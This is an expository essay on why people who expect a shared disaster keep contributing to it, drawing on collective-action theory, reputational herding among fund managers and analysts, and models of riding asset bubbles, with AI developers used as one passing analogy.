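# Why people who expect a shared disaster keep taking part in what causes it

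## The puzzle, and the theory of collective action behind it

People often take part in an activity that they expect to end badly for everyone, including themselves. A banker keeps lending into a housing market that looks to him like a bubble, a commuter who worries about climate change drives to work, and an AI developer who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe trains the next model. Most attempts to explain this behavior start from the theory of collective action, the study of when people with a common interest act on it.

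A shared hazard is a possible disaster that would harm many people at once, including those who help to cause it. Participation means continuing an activity that adds to the hazard, such as lending, buying, emitting or building. A private belief is what a person really thinks about the hazard, which may differ from what that person says at work. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. If every trader on a floor privately expects a crash but thinks he is the only one who does, they all hold the same private belief, but it isn't common knowledge.

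The banker can expect the crash and still take part in what causes it without being a fool, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### When taking part pays

Take an actor who cares only about its own gains and losses. It does best to take part when

b > (1 − r) × Δp × L

Here b is the actor's private gain from taking part, in profit, salary or standing. Δp is how much the actor's participation raises the probability of the disaster, L is what the actor itself would lose in the disaster, and r is the chance that someone else takes its place if it withdraws. Withdrawal lowers the risk only if nobody steps in, which happens with probability 1 − r, so the right-hand side is the expected loss that the actor can avert by withdrawing.

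Suppose that five firms each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and that each gains 5 by taking part.

| Each firm's loss in the disaster (L) | Chance of replacement (r) | Expected loss a firm averts by abstaining | Each firm's choice | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | takes part | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| 300 | 0 | 6 | abstains | 0 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 3 | takes part | 5 − 30 = −25 |

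With a loss of 100, each firm takes part because it gains 5 and adds only 2 to its own expected loss. But the five contributions add up to a 10% risk, so every firm ends at −5, when each would have ended at 0 if all had abstained. With a loss of 300, each firm abstains. But if a firm that abstains has an even chance of being replaced, all five take part again and end up far worse off than they did with a loss of 100.

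When L is above 50, the five firms are better off if they all abstain. But a single firm that doesn't expect to be replaced abstains only when L is above 250. Between those figures, all five take part and end up worse off than if they had all abstained. More firms of the same kind would widen that range. Replacement also widens it, raising the upper limit to 500 at r = 0.5.

The condition does not include the total probability of disaster. If some outside cause already made the disaster 50% likely, each firm's calculation would come out the same. A firm's managers can therefore think the danger is high and still carry on, so we cannot infer what they believe from the firm's conduct alone. Either of two beliefs is enough to explain why a firm with 300 at stake takes part. Its managers may think that their contribution is below 1.7 percentage points rather than 2, or they may accept the 2 points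 but put the chance of replacement above one in six.

Selfishness explains much of why the firms take part. When L is 100, a firm loses 2 from its own participation, and the other four lose a total of 8. Managers who counted everybody's losses as their own would weigh a loss of 10 against a gain of 5 and stop, at least if nobody were ready to replace them.

### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption, which he found throughout the social sciences, that people who share an interest will act on it. His counterexample was a competitive industry. All the firms want a high price, but each also wants to keep selling as long as another unit brings in more than it costs to make. Output rises, the price falls, and profits can fall with it. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would do even worse, because the price would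 fall just as far and the firm would have less to sell.

Olson applied the same reasoning to lobbies and unions. A tariff helps every producer in an industry, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it, and one producer's dues make no visible difference. So a self-interested producer keeps his money. According to Olson, he would keep it even when neither he nor any of his competitors doubted that the campaign was good for them. Economists call such a benefit a public good, which Olson defined as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of the group once any member has it. Lower risks of a financial crash and of severe climate change both fit this definition. Free riding means leaving others to provide a public good because one benefits either way.

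Olson argued that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody changes plans because of it. A sensible member therefore has no reason to keep contributing out of fear that others will stop if he does. As evidence, Olson pointed to taxes, since no major modern state had managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it could draw on.

Olson made exceptions for coercion, for separate rewards that only contributors receive, and for small groups. The last exception matters here because a handful of banks or AI laboratories may account for much of a hazard. Olson thought members of a small group may act voluntarily, though usually too little, and that smaller members tend to exploit larger ones. For example, if one of the five firms would lose 300 in the disaster, the others would lose 100 each, and no one replaces a firm that abstains, then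 the firm with the most to lose abstains while the other four carry on. This lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, and the four benefit without giving anything up.

Three years after Olson, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a similar problem, but with a harmful act instead of a withheld payment. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 article, a herdsman keeps cattle on a pasture open to all. Adding one animal brings him nearly +1, because he keeps all the proceeds. The overgrazing counts as −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. With ten equal herdsmen, each bears a tenth of the loss, and the comparison has the same form as the firm's 5 against 2.

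Hardin then briefly offered a different explanation. He wrote that natural selection favours psychological denial, since a person can gain by denying a truth even while society suffers for it. His calculation doesn't depend on denial, because a herdsman who clearly foresees the ruin still adds the animal. Whether participants in real hazards foresee the harm or deny it is an empirical question, and much of the later evidence bears on it.

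Discussion of the problem predates both authors and goes back at least to David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea through John Stuart Mill, who used it in 1848 to defend legal limits on working hours.

Mill supposed that every worker might gain from a nine-hour day, yet each would gain by working a tenth hour if most others stopped at nine. Vilfredo Pareto argued more generally that when everyone else refrains from a harmful act, a person who commits it gains far more than he loses as a member of the community.

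Olson's argument predicts less cooperation than actually occurs. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that it soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", yet people do contribute to strikes, marches and clean-ups. Hardin also narrowed his own claim. In Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that an unmanaged commons ends in ruin, which allows that a managed one might not. Free riding therefore explains why restraint is hard but does not show that it is impossible.

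### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

With a loss of 100 each, the five firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

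A firm gets 3 if it takes part alone, 0 if all five abstain, −5 if all five take part, and −8 if it abstains alone. Taking part is better by 3 whatever the others do. A firm can see this from its own payoffs alone, so better information about the others' beliefs would not change its choice.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) analyzed situations in which many people each make an either-or choice that affects the others. He compared what a person gets from each option as more of the others show restraint. An important quantity in his analysis is k, the size of the smallest group that gains by restraining itself even though everyone else carries on. For the five firms, k is 3. If three abstain, the risk falls to 4% and each of them ends at −4, slightly better than −5. The other two end at +1, which the three will resent. The pact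 also needs enforcement, because any one of the three could move from −4 to −1 by taking part after all.

Sometimes no such group exists. In Schelling's example of whaling, if enough vessels hunt without limit, those that hold back gain nothing from their restraint, however many they are. The result then depends on how many vessels stay outside the pact. Newcomers who take the place of those holding back have a similar effect, because they undo what the pact achieves.

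Schelling opened with a case that is harder to classify, that of hockey players who skated without helmets. In 1969 a hockey stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green, a Boston player, and *Newsweek* asked why players still didn't wear helmets. One said it was foolish not to wear one, "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers knew he did not. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

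The players said they went without helmets out of vanity, fear of losing efficiency, and fear of ridicule. A rule deals with the ridicule in a way that a player's own resolve cannot, because wearing a helmet might look cowardly when it is voluntary but not when everyone has to.

Some of these players may have been in a different game. Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) distinguished two problems that look alike from outside. In Hammond's restatement (*Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, 2008), the "isolation paradox" is a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking ranks, whatever the others do. In the "assurance problem", restraint is the best choice if and only if all the others restrain themselves. Universal restraint and universal participation are both equilibria of the assurance problem, meaning that nobody gains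 by departing from either one alone.

A small change turns the five firms' dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose regulators and customers impose a penalty of 4 on a firm that takes part alone, but do nothing when several firms take part. The lone participant now gets −1 instead of 3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining. Each firm therefore does better by abstaining if the other four abstain, but it still does better by taking part if even one of them does.

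A firm should then abstain only if it thinks the chance that all four others will abstain is above three in four. If its managers treat the four decisions as independent, they need to be about 93% confident that each firm will abstain. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reached the same three-in-four threshold with two hunters. A hunter can catch a hare alone, worth 3, or join in hunting a stag, worth 4 if the other hunter also joins and nothing otherwise. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either will hunt the hare. Skyrms also agreed with Hume that the problem gets worse as the group grows, because each extra hunter is one more person to trust.

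Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma have a 60% chance of meeting again after each round. One strategy is always to defect, and the other is to cooperate until the partner defects and then always defect. Two cooperators can expect 7.5 each over the whole series, while a defector who meets a cooperator can expect 7. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation, but it is still risky, because a cooperator who meets a defector can expect 4, compared with 5 for defecting. The effect disappears if the chance of another round is below 50%. This is only partly encouraging for a shared hazard, because the players must be able to see who is taking part, and there must be later rounds after the disaster in which they can respond.

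The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without enforcement leaves each party with a reason to break it. In an assurance game, Schelling argued, it may be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to make the right choice, although people already in the bad equilibrium may need an organized switch. Theorists have since used the same ideas to model AI races.

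It is hard to tell from what people say whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who says "I would stop if the others stopped" may be in an assurance game, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers universal restraint to universal participation, and can sincerely call for a rule that binds everybody. The helmet vote therefore fits either game. Only a player in an assurance game would choose to stop once the others had, and shared hazards rarely give anyone a chance to observe that choice.

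### What common knowledge adds

Even if all five firms are in the assurance game, where each would gladly stop if the rest did, they may all carry on. Each firm will stop only if it expects the others to stop, and they will stop only if they expect the same of it. A firm that has privately learned that its rivals are willing to stop still can't safely do so, because they may not know that it is willing too.

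In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, everyone then knows that everyone knows, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor. For the same reason, a public statement of what all insiders already believe can change what they do.

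This has some experimental support. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues let participants choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working together for a higher one, which they received only if their partner made the same choice. More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told each of them, or when each learned the payoffs separately. This was a coordination game, with no temptation to cheat a cooperating partner, so the result is only weak evidence about behavior in a prisoner's dilemma.

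Michael Chwe, who wrote *Rational Ritual*, recalled in Good Authority's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* that people studying collective action in the late 1980s thought mostly about free riding and much less about how people communicate. He argued that many people are reluctant to act alone but willing to act with others. They may hold back because they don't know that others are willing too, rather than because they are selfish.

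### Six explanations to test

The theory leaves at least six explanations for why someone might keep contributing to a hazard they say they fear. All of these explanations can be true of the same person.

1. The belief is weak, or the person does not hold it. People may repeat a warning because it is fashionable or useful to them, or hold it too vaguely for it to guide a decision. What they do with their own money is better evidence than what they say, though still imperfect.
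2. One's own effect is small. Either Δp is tiny, as it is for a single driver, or r is close to 1. The replacement argument, the claim that someone else would do the same work anyway, is a claim about r, and experimenters have tested how far it sways people. If this explanation is right, actors with a large and irreplaceable share of the hazard should behave differently from the rest.
3. Leaving early is costly. An investor who sells two years before a crash gives up two years of gains, and nobody announces the date in advance. Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, was talking about this in 2007 when he said that his bank had to keep dancing while the music played.
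4. Colleagues, employers or clients punish dissent. Part of b is then the avoidance of a penalty, and people with secure positions should be readier to stop.
5. People underestimate how many others would stop too. This matters most in an assurance game, where correcting the mistake could change behaviour without any new law. In a pure prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing.
6. The actor thinks that taking part reduces the risk. A cautious lender may expect to displace a reckless one, and an AI company may expect to make the technology safer than its rivals would. Δp is then negative, and taking part makes sense even at some private cost. The claim depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes, and the people who make it usually collect b as well.

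## Herding and the career cost of dissent, 1936–2000

People who manage other people's money can lose their jobs for being wrong, and they may be more likely to lose them if they were wrong alone. Career risk, the chance of losing a job or reputation by acting differently from one's peers, can keep professionals in an activity they privately expect to end badly.

The best-known statement of the idea is in John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936): "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He drew this conclusion from the position of the long-term investor, who buys an asset for what it will earn over many years, whatever other investors think of it this month. Keynes thought that such investors did the most for the public interest but would be criticized the most wherever committees, boards or banks ran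 the money. Most people see them as eccentric and rash. If they succeed, people take it as further proof of rashness, and if they fail in the short run, which is very likely, they get little mercy.

Keynes had said something similar about bankers in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), just after the German banking crisis of July that year. He wrote that a "sound" banker is someone who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him, rather than someone who foresees danger and avoids it. The convention Keynes had in mind was the margin, the gap between the value of a borrower's security and the size of the loan. Bankers regarded a margin of 20 to 30% as adequate and one of 50% as highly conservative. But by August 1931 share prices in most countries had fallen by 40 to 50% on average, as had the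 prices of many important commodities. A banker who had followed the usual rule therefore lost his protection at the same time as the others who had followed it.

Keynes didn't think these bankers had seen the collapse coming, however. He called them blind by nature, and said he only wished there were a bankers' conspiracy. But a banker who sees the danger but is afraid to act alone will make the same loans as a blind one, and can use the same excuse afterwards.

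### Scharfstein and Stein's model

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled why a banker might follow his peers despite his doubts. They showed that managers who care about their reputations in the job market may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Copying peers for this reason while privately believing something else is called reputational herding.

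Two managers, Ann and Ben, decide in turn whether to buy the same kind of asset. Each is either able or poor at the job, and nobody knows which, not even the managers themselves. Each privately receives a good or a bad signal about the asset. An able manager's signal contains real information, while a poor manager's is noise. Two able managers always receive the same signal because both signals reflect the same facts, but a poor manager's signal matches another manager's only by chance. Ann decides first, and Ben sees her decision before making his own. Then everyone learns how the asset turned out, and employers revise their opinion of both managers. Ann and Ben care only about that opinion and have no share in the profits.

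Inés Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011) give the algebra for a symmetric case. Suppose, for example, that half of all managers are able and the asset is as likely to succeed as to fail. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and a poor manager's is right half the time.

Ann receives a good signal, which raises the chance of success to 65%. Employers will, on average, put the chance that she is able at 50% if she follows the signal and 40% if she goes against it. So she buys, and Ben can tell that her signal was good.

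Ben's signal is bad, which cancels Ann's and returns the chance of success to 50%. If the asset gains 2 when it succeeds and loses 3 when it fails, Ben's employer would lose 0.5 on average by buying, so Ben should refuse. But suppose employers take each decision as an honest report of the manager's signal. Their estimate of the chance that Ben is able will then be as follows.

| Ben's decision | Asset succeeds | Asset fails | Average |
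|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, as Ann did | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Refuses | 13% | 53% | 33% |

If Ben refused, he would reveal that his signal differed from Ann's. Two able managers never receive different signals, so at least one of them must be poor. Ben's expected reputation would fall from 50% to 33% before anyone had seen how the asset performs, and he can avoid this by buying.

Employers who understand Ben's position will realize that he would buy whatever his signal was, so they leave their estimate at 50% when he buys. That is still better for him than the 33% he can expect if he refuses and they take the refusal as a sign of a bad signal. So he buys, his employer loses 0.5 on average, and nobody learns what his signal was.

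Keynes's maxim isn't quite true in this example. Ben's reputation is slightly better if he is right alone (53%) than if he and Ann are both wrong (46%), and he copies her mainly because being wrong alone is so much worse. The maxim becomes true when able managers are less reliable. If their signals are right only 75% of the time, the two outcomes are equal. At 60%, a manager who is wrong along with another has a reputation of 57%, compared with 40% for one who is right alone. Keynes's remark therefore fits best where even good forecasters are often wrong, as they are about crashes.

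Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on the correlation between able managers' signals. If those signals were independent, Ben could expect a reputation of 45% whether he bought or refused, so he would have no reason to hide his doubts. But Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), showed that the two reputations are equal only when success and failure are equally likely at the start. Suppose the asset had a 60% chance of success before anyone received a signal. After Ann buys, Ben's bad signal again cancels her good one, which leaves the chance at 60%. Even with independent signals, he can now expect a reputation of 48% if he buys and 42% if he refuses, because success is more likely than failure and he would be judged by whether he chose correctly. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that such herding is certain to start in a long enough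 line of managers. Correlated signals give managers another motive to herd, because they can share the blame if they fail.

The assumption that managers don't know their own ability matters more. Ottaviani and Sørensen pointed out that managers with private evidence of their ability can gain by showing it. Suppose a manager is thought 50% likely to be able, and able managers always agree. Universal copying breaks down once favorable private evidence makes a manager more than two-thirds likely to be able. Some of the weaker managers then contradict their predecessor to look able, and this "antiherding" is inefficient too.

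Pressure to conform can come from the stock market as well as from an employer. Brandenburger and colleagues modeled managers who care about their company's current share price. These managers may make the choice the market expects, even when they have better information. This can continue no matter how many privately informed firms face the same decision.

### Information cascades

People can also copy one another without any concern for their reputations. Abhijit Banerjee described how this happens in a 1992 paper, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch did so in another that year. In an information cascade, one person after another sets aside their own evidence because earlier choices seem more informative.

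The standard illustration uses an urn with three balls, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red. People take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which color they think is in the majority. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own ball. Suppose the first two people draw red and say "red". The third person draws blue but can infer the two red draws, and two reds against one blue make a red majority twice as likely as a blue one. The third person therefore says "red" as well. The fourth learns nothing from that guess and is in the same position, as is everyone after.

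With these rules, the group settles on the wrong color one time in five, compared with one time in three for a person guessing from a single ball. If people announced their draws instead of their guesses, a large group would almost never be wrong.

The third person believes that most of the balls are red. Ben, by contrast, buys despite thinking the purchase is a bad one, although seeing Ann buy has raised his estimate of success from 35% to 50%. In an anonymous survey, most people in a cascade would say they believed in their choice, while many in a reputational herd would admit doubts. Anonymity removes much of the career risk of dissent, which may be why some employees of AI companies have signed public appeals without giving their names.

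New evidence can easily end a cascade. If someone draws a blue ball in front of everyone after the first two red guesses, the next person's own draw matters again. But a person who follows the crowd for career reasons will stop only if he believes others will not hold dissent against him.

Cascades are a doubtful explanation of stock market bubbles. In the urn game, the terms for guessing red are the same after ten people have done so as after one. But share prices rise as people buy, so the price already reflects much of what earlier buyers knew. Romano's review of the theory, *Informational cascades in financial economics*, found that cascades rarely occur where prices adjust continuously to trades. More complicated kinds of uncertainty can still briefly cause herding and significant mispricing. Cascades may explain more about decisions whose terms adjust slowly, such as bank lending or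 corporate investment.

### When a manager who expects a crash stays in

Scharfstein and Stein's managers care about their reputation, which is abstract, so the same conflict is easier to see with the chance of being fired. Suppose a fund manager thinks there is a 60% chance of a crash within a year. If she stays in the market and it crashes, she has a 10% chance of being fired, since her rivals will have lost money too. If she sells and there is no crash, she has a 50% chance of being fired for missing the gains. She keeps her job if she stays and there is no crash, or if she sells and there is one.

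Staying gives her a 6% chance of dismissal (0.6 × 10%) and leaving gives her a 20% chance (0.4 × 50%). So she stays, although she thinks a crash is more likely than not. The two risks are equal when

0.1 × c = 0.5 × (1 − c)

where c is the probability of a crash. This gives a c of about 83%, and below that figure she keeps her clients in the market.

Her clients would want to leave much sooner. If they stand to gain 20% in a year without a crash and lose 40% in a year with one, they should get out once the probability of a crash is above one-third. At her estimate of 60%, they can expect to lose 16%. When the probability is between 33% and 83%, her interests conflict with theirs. If she stays in the market, they can infer only that she thinks a crash is less than 83% likely.

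The threshold depends on how the two penalties compare. If she had a 25% chance of dismissal for losing money in a crash, the threshold would fall to 67%. If employers punished both mistakes equally, it would be 50%, and she would act on what she thought more likely. Rules that protect people who dissent can therefore lower the threshold, as can rules that punish people who fail with the crowd.

The example leaves out two complications. A manager who correctly forecasts a crash can still lose her job if the crash comes a year late. Employers also face pressure from their staff. Chuck Prince of Citigroup argued that his bankers would have left if the bank had pulled back.

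### Evidence from mutual funds

Herding is hard to show because people can act alike without copying each other. Devenow and Welch (1996) noted that many investors may buy the same "hot" stocks simply because related information reached them at the same time. A better test compares people who have more to lose by dissenting with people who have less.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison compared managers by age. They followed 453 people who were running American growth funds, or growth and income funds, at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Their data had 1,320 observations, each covering one manager at one fund for one year. In 15.5% of these, the manager had a "termination", which they defined as leaving the post and then either disappearing from the industry's records or managing less money. Some of these managers may have left by choice,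 although the group that disappeared from the records had, on average, performed worst before leaving.

A bad year put young managers' jobs at greater risk. Doing ten percentage points worse than the average manager raised the chance of losing the job by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for one ten years younger. Young managers could not offset this risk by doing very well. For those under 45, falling another ten points behind the market raised the chance of termination by about 17 points, while getting another ten points ahead lowered it by only about 3.

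Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether fund companies punished unusual choices as well as bad results. They measured how far each fund's mix of industries, and the risk specific to its holdings, differed from those of similar funds. The table shows how many percentage points a fairly large departure from the norm (one standard deviation) added to a manager's chance of termination at a given level of performance.

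| Manager's age and type of departure | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 35, unusual mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| 45, unusual mix of industries | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| 35, unusual level of risk | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| 45, unusual level of risk | +2.0 | −2.2 |

The figures 4.5, 2.7 and 5.5 are statistically significant, but the others could be due to chance. A manager who did badly was clearly in more trouble if he had also been unconventional, especially if he was young. There is no clear evidence that companies punished unconventional managers who succeeded. The figures therefore support Keynes's point about the lack of mercy, but not his stronger claim that it is better to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

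The managers' behavior was consistent with these incentives. A manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm and took a level of risk about 12% closer. These differences are modest, and age, fund size, fund type and the year together explained only about a tenth of the variation in how conventional a fund was.

Chevalier and Ellison also described Jeff Vinik, who closely resembled the dissenter in the dismissal example. He ran Magellan, Fidelity Investments' flagship fund. The press criticized him for concentrating on technology stocks in 1995, although Magellan beat 80% of growth funds that year. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six percentage points and left. *The New York Times* wrote that his problem was "not his underperformance, but how he did it."

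Fund companies may have good reasons to dislike unusual portfolios. A company that sells a "growth" fund has more or less promised its customers a certain style of investing, and they can reasonably object if the manager buys bonds. Replacing a manager who has trailed the market can also reduce the resulting withdrawals, by almost half in one of Chevalier and Ellison's estimates. A company might therefore fire an unlucky dissenter even if its directors thought he was good at his job.

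The study doesn't show what any manager believed. A 35-year-old who stayed close to the average may have been hiding doubts or may have had none. The study also covered years without a crash, and holding more technology stocks than one's peers is a much milder form of dissent than leaving the market. But the figures do show that young managers had a reason to keep any doubts to themselves.

### Evidence from analysts

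Securities analysts put their forecasts of company earnings in writing, so researchers can compare them with both the consensus and the actual results. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At a given level of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. Hong and colleagues also found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

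This is closer to direct evidence of a penalty for dissent, because it separates being different from being wrong. The penalty may have weakened since. In her master's dissertation, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), Maria Marcelino studied forecasts by about 18,500 American analysts between 1983 and 2013. She also found that bold analysts were more likely to lose their jobs, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier research. It was weaker still after 2003, by which time regulators had introduced rules on selective disclosure and conflicts of interest at investment firms.

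Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts with more experience and a better record were more likely to make bold forecasts. This could be for reasons other than fear, since analysts who have been right before have good reason to trust themselves. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding ones, so an employer who discourages them loses useful information.

Analysts can become cautious again after changing jobs. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding among analysts who have just moved to a new employer, possibly because the workplace is unfamiliar. These analysts already have experience, so the finding fits the idea that people conform more when their standing is uncertain. Overall, the herding did not significantly affect the accuracy of their forecasts.

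Outsiders can easily mistake twenty matching forecasts for twenty independent opinions, when some may be copies. According to *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysts' forecasts are correlated partly because analysts publish them one after another, and this makes the consensus less reliable.

### When it pays to stand out

Some people advance by disagreeing with their peers. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), looked at which analysts moved to more prestigious brokerage houses and which moved down. Accuracy helped, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell, and across the profession during the stock market mania of the late 1990s.

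Brokerage houses promoted analysts who departed from the consensus in ways that were good for business, so the career risk of dissent depended on its direction. In a boom, an analyst who warns of a crash both disagrees with colleagues and hurts business. The penalty for pessimism may therefore be greatest just when a warning would be most useful.

Theorists have also suggested that young professionals would be bolder than their elders. In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, young managers exaggerate their differences from others to look sure of their information, while older ones become reluctant to change course. Chevalier and Ellison found the opposite among fund managers. They suggested that young fund managers don't yet know how good they are, and so have no private confidence to display.

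New fund managers may still take other risks. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* argues that they gain from short-term investments, which reveal their skill sooner, and that they can limit the damage by leaving the business if they do badly. But a bet on a crash with no known date may take years to pay off, so it is a poor way for a newcomer to get noticed.

Concern for reputation can also make people slow to leave a failing project and then lead many of them to leave at once. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (2013), by Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, models managers who put off abandoning bad projects because quitting would make them look less able. A public shock then forces a small fraction of managers to quit, regardless of ability. Many others whose projects the shock did not touch quit too, because observers can't easily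 tell them from those who were forced out. Managers who expect such a shock have even more reason to wait for it, so hopeless projects pile up beforehand.

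## Staying in a bubble one has recognized, 1996–2004

A fund manager who follows the crowd to keep her job protects herself at her clients' expense. But even an investor with no boss or clients can have a good reason to hold an asset he knows is overpriced, because the price may rise further before it falls. Riding a bubble means holding such an asset in the hope of selling before the fall. In the years around the technology crash of 2000, economists worked out when this is profitable and looked for evidence that well-informed investors had done it.

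### Why informed traders may not stop a bubble

Many economists used to think that bubbles could hardly get started. If a share is worth 50 and sells for 100, informed traders can sell it. They can also sell it short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. This selling should push the price back towards 50. Brunnermeier quotes Eugene Fama's 1965 remark that sophisticated traders may cause bubbles "to burst before they really get under way." The finance researcher Stefan Nagel called such trading "the main argument for why bubbles could not happen" in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks*.

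Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, replied that most informed traders use other people's money. They imagined two identical contracts for German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. If both prices move to 242,500, he makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he must pay the exchange 5,000 at once, even though he now stands to gain twice as much from holding on. If he can't find the money, he has to close the trade at a loss.

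When a trader loses money, his investors can't tell whether he was unlucky or is bad at his job, so some of them leave. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund whose trades return x times its money ends up with ax + 1 − a times the original amount, where a measures how strongly investors react to performance. If a is 3, a fund that loses 10% on its trades keeps only 70% of its original money, because investors withdraw another 20%. They withdraw it just when the mispricing is largest and the trade most promising. A trader who foresees this will bet less from the start.

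Shleifer and Vishny modeled an asset that was too cheap, but a manager who bets against an expensive one can run into the same trouble. Jeff Vinik had left the Magellan fund in 1996 after moving out of shares too early. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms, resisted internet stocks for longer. According to *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004), Tiger sold almost all its technology stocks in 1999. In October it lengthened the wait for withdrawals from three months to six, but investors still took out about a quarter of its Jaguar fund's assets in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he would close the business, just as technology stocks began to fall.

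If Tiger had merely avoided these stocks, it would have missed gains without losing money. But Jaguar's returns moved as if the fund also had a small bet against the stocks, so it fits Shleifer and Vishny's account fairly well.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros, knew that technology stocks were overpriced, but he expected the bubble to burst too early, in the spring of 1999. Between July and September that year, Soros's firm raised technology from less than 20% of its stock portfolio to about 60%. New money flowed in while prices rose. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) quotes Druckenmiller's explanation: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000, after prices fell.

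Fear of withdrawals can explain why a manager would not bet against a bubble, but not why he would put more than half of his portfolio into one.

### The Abreu–Brunnermeier model

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a new technology makes share prices grow at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r. (In the collective-action condition earlier, r stood for the chance of replacement.) The companies' prospects justify this growth until some random date, after which enthusiastic investors still keep paying more. Professional traders notice the overpricing one after another, over a period of η (eta) years. A trader who notices it knows that it began within the last η years but not exactly when, so she can't tell whether she is among the first or the last to notice.

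The enthusiasts can absorb some selling, but the bubble bursts once a fraction κ (kappa) of the professionals have sold, and the rest can no longer get the high price. The professionals therefore face a synchronization problem. Each would leave if enough others left at the same time, but none knows when the others will.

A trader who has noticed must keep deciding whether to stay. Let β (beta) be the fraction of the price that a burst would wipe out. Let h be the hazard rate, which is the chance of a burst per unit of time, given that the bubble has survived so far. Over a short time Δ, a dollar in shares earns about (g − r)Δ more than a dollar in cash if nothing happens. The chance of a burst in that time is hΔ, and a burst costs β. She should stay as long as the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, (g − r)Δ > hΔβ, and dividing by Δβ gives the rule:

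h < (g − r)/β

If shares return 15 percentage points a year more than cash and a burst would cut their value by 30%, the trader stays in while the hazard rate is below 0.15/0.30, or 0.5 a year. At that rate, the chance of a burst in the next month is about 4%. On shares worth 100, she would risk an expected loss of 1.25 over that month to earn an extra 1.25. If the rate stayed at 0.5 for a year, the chance of a burst within that year would be 39%. So she can think a crash this year is quite likely and still be right to stay in today.

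This rule doesn't include her effect on the disaster. She sells to avoid the loss, and selling in time protects her, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to any disaster that strikes everyone.

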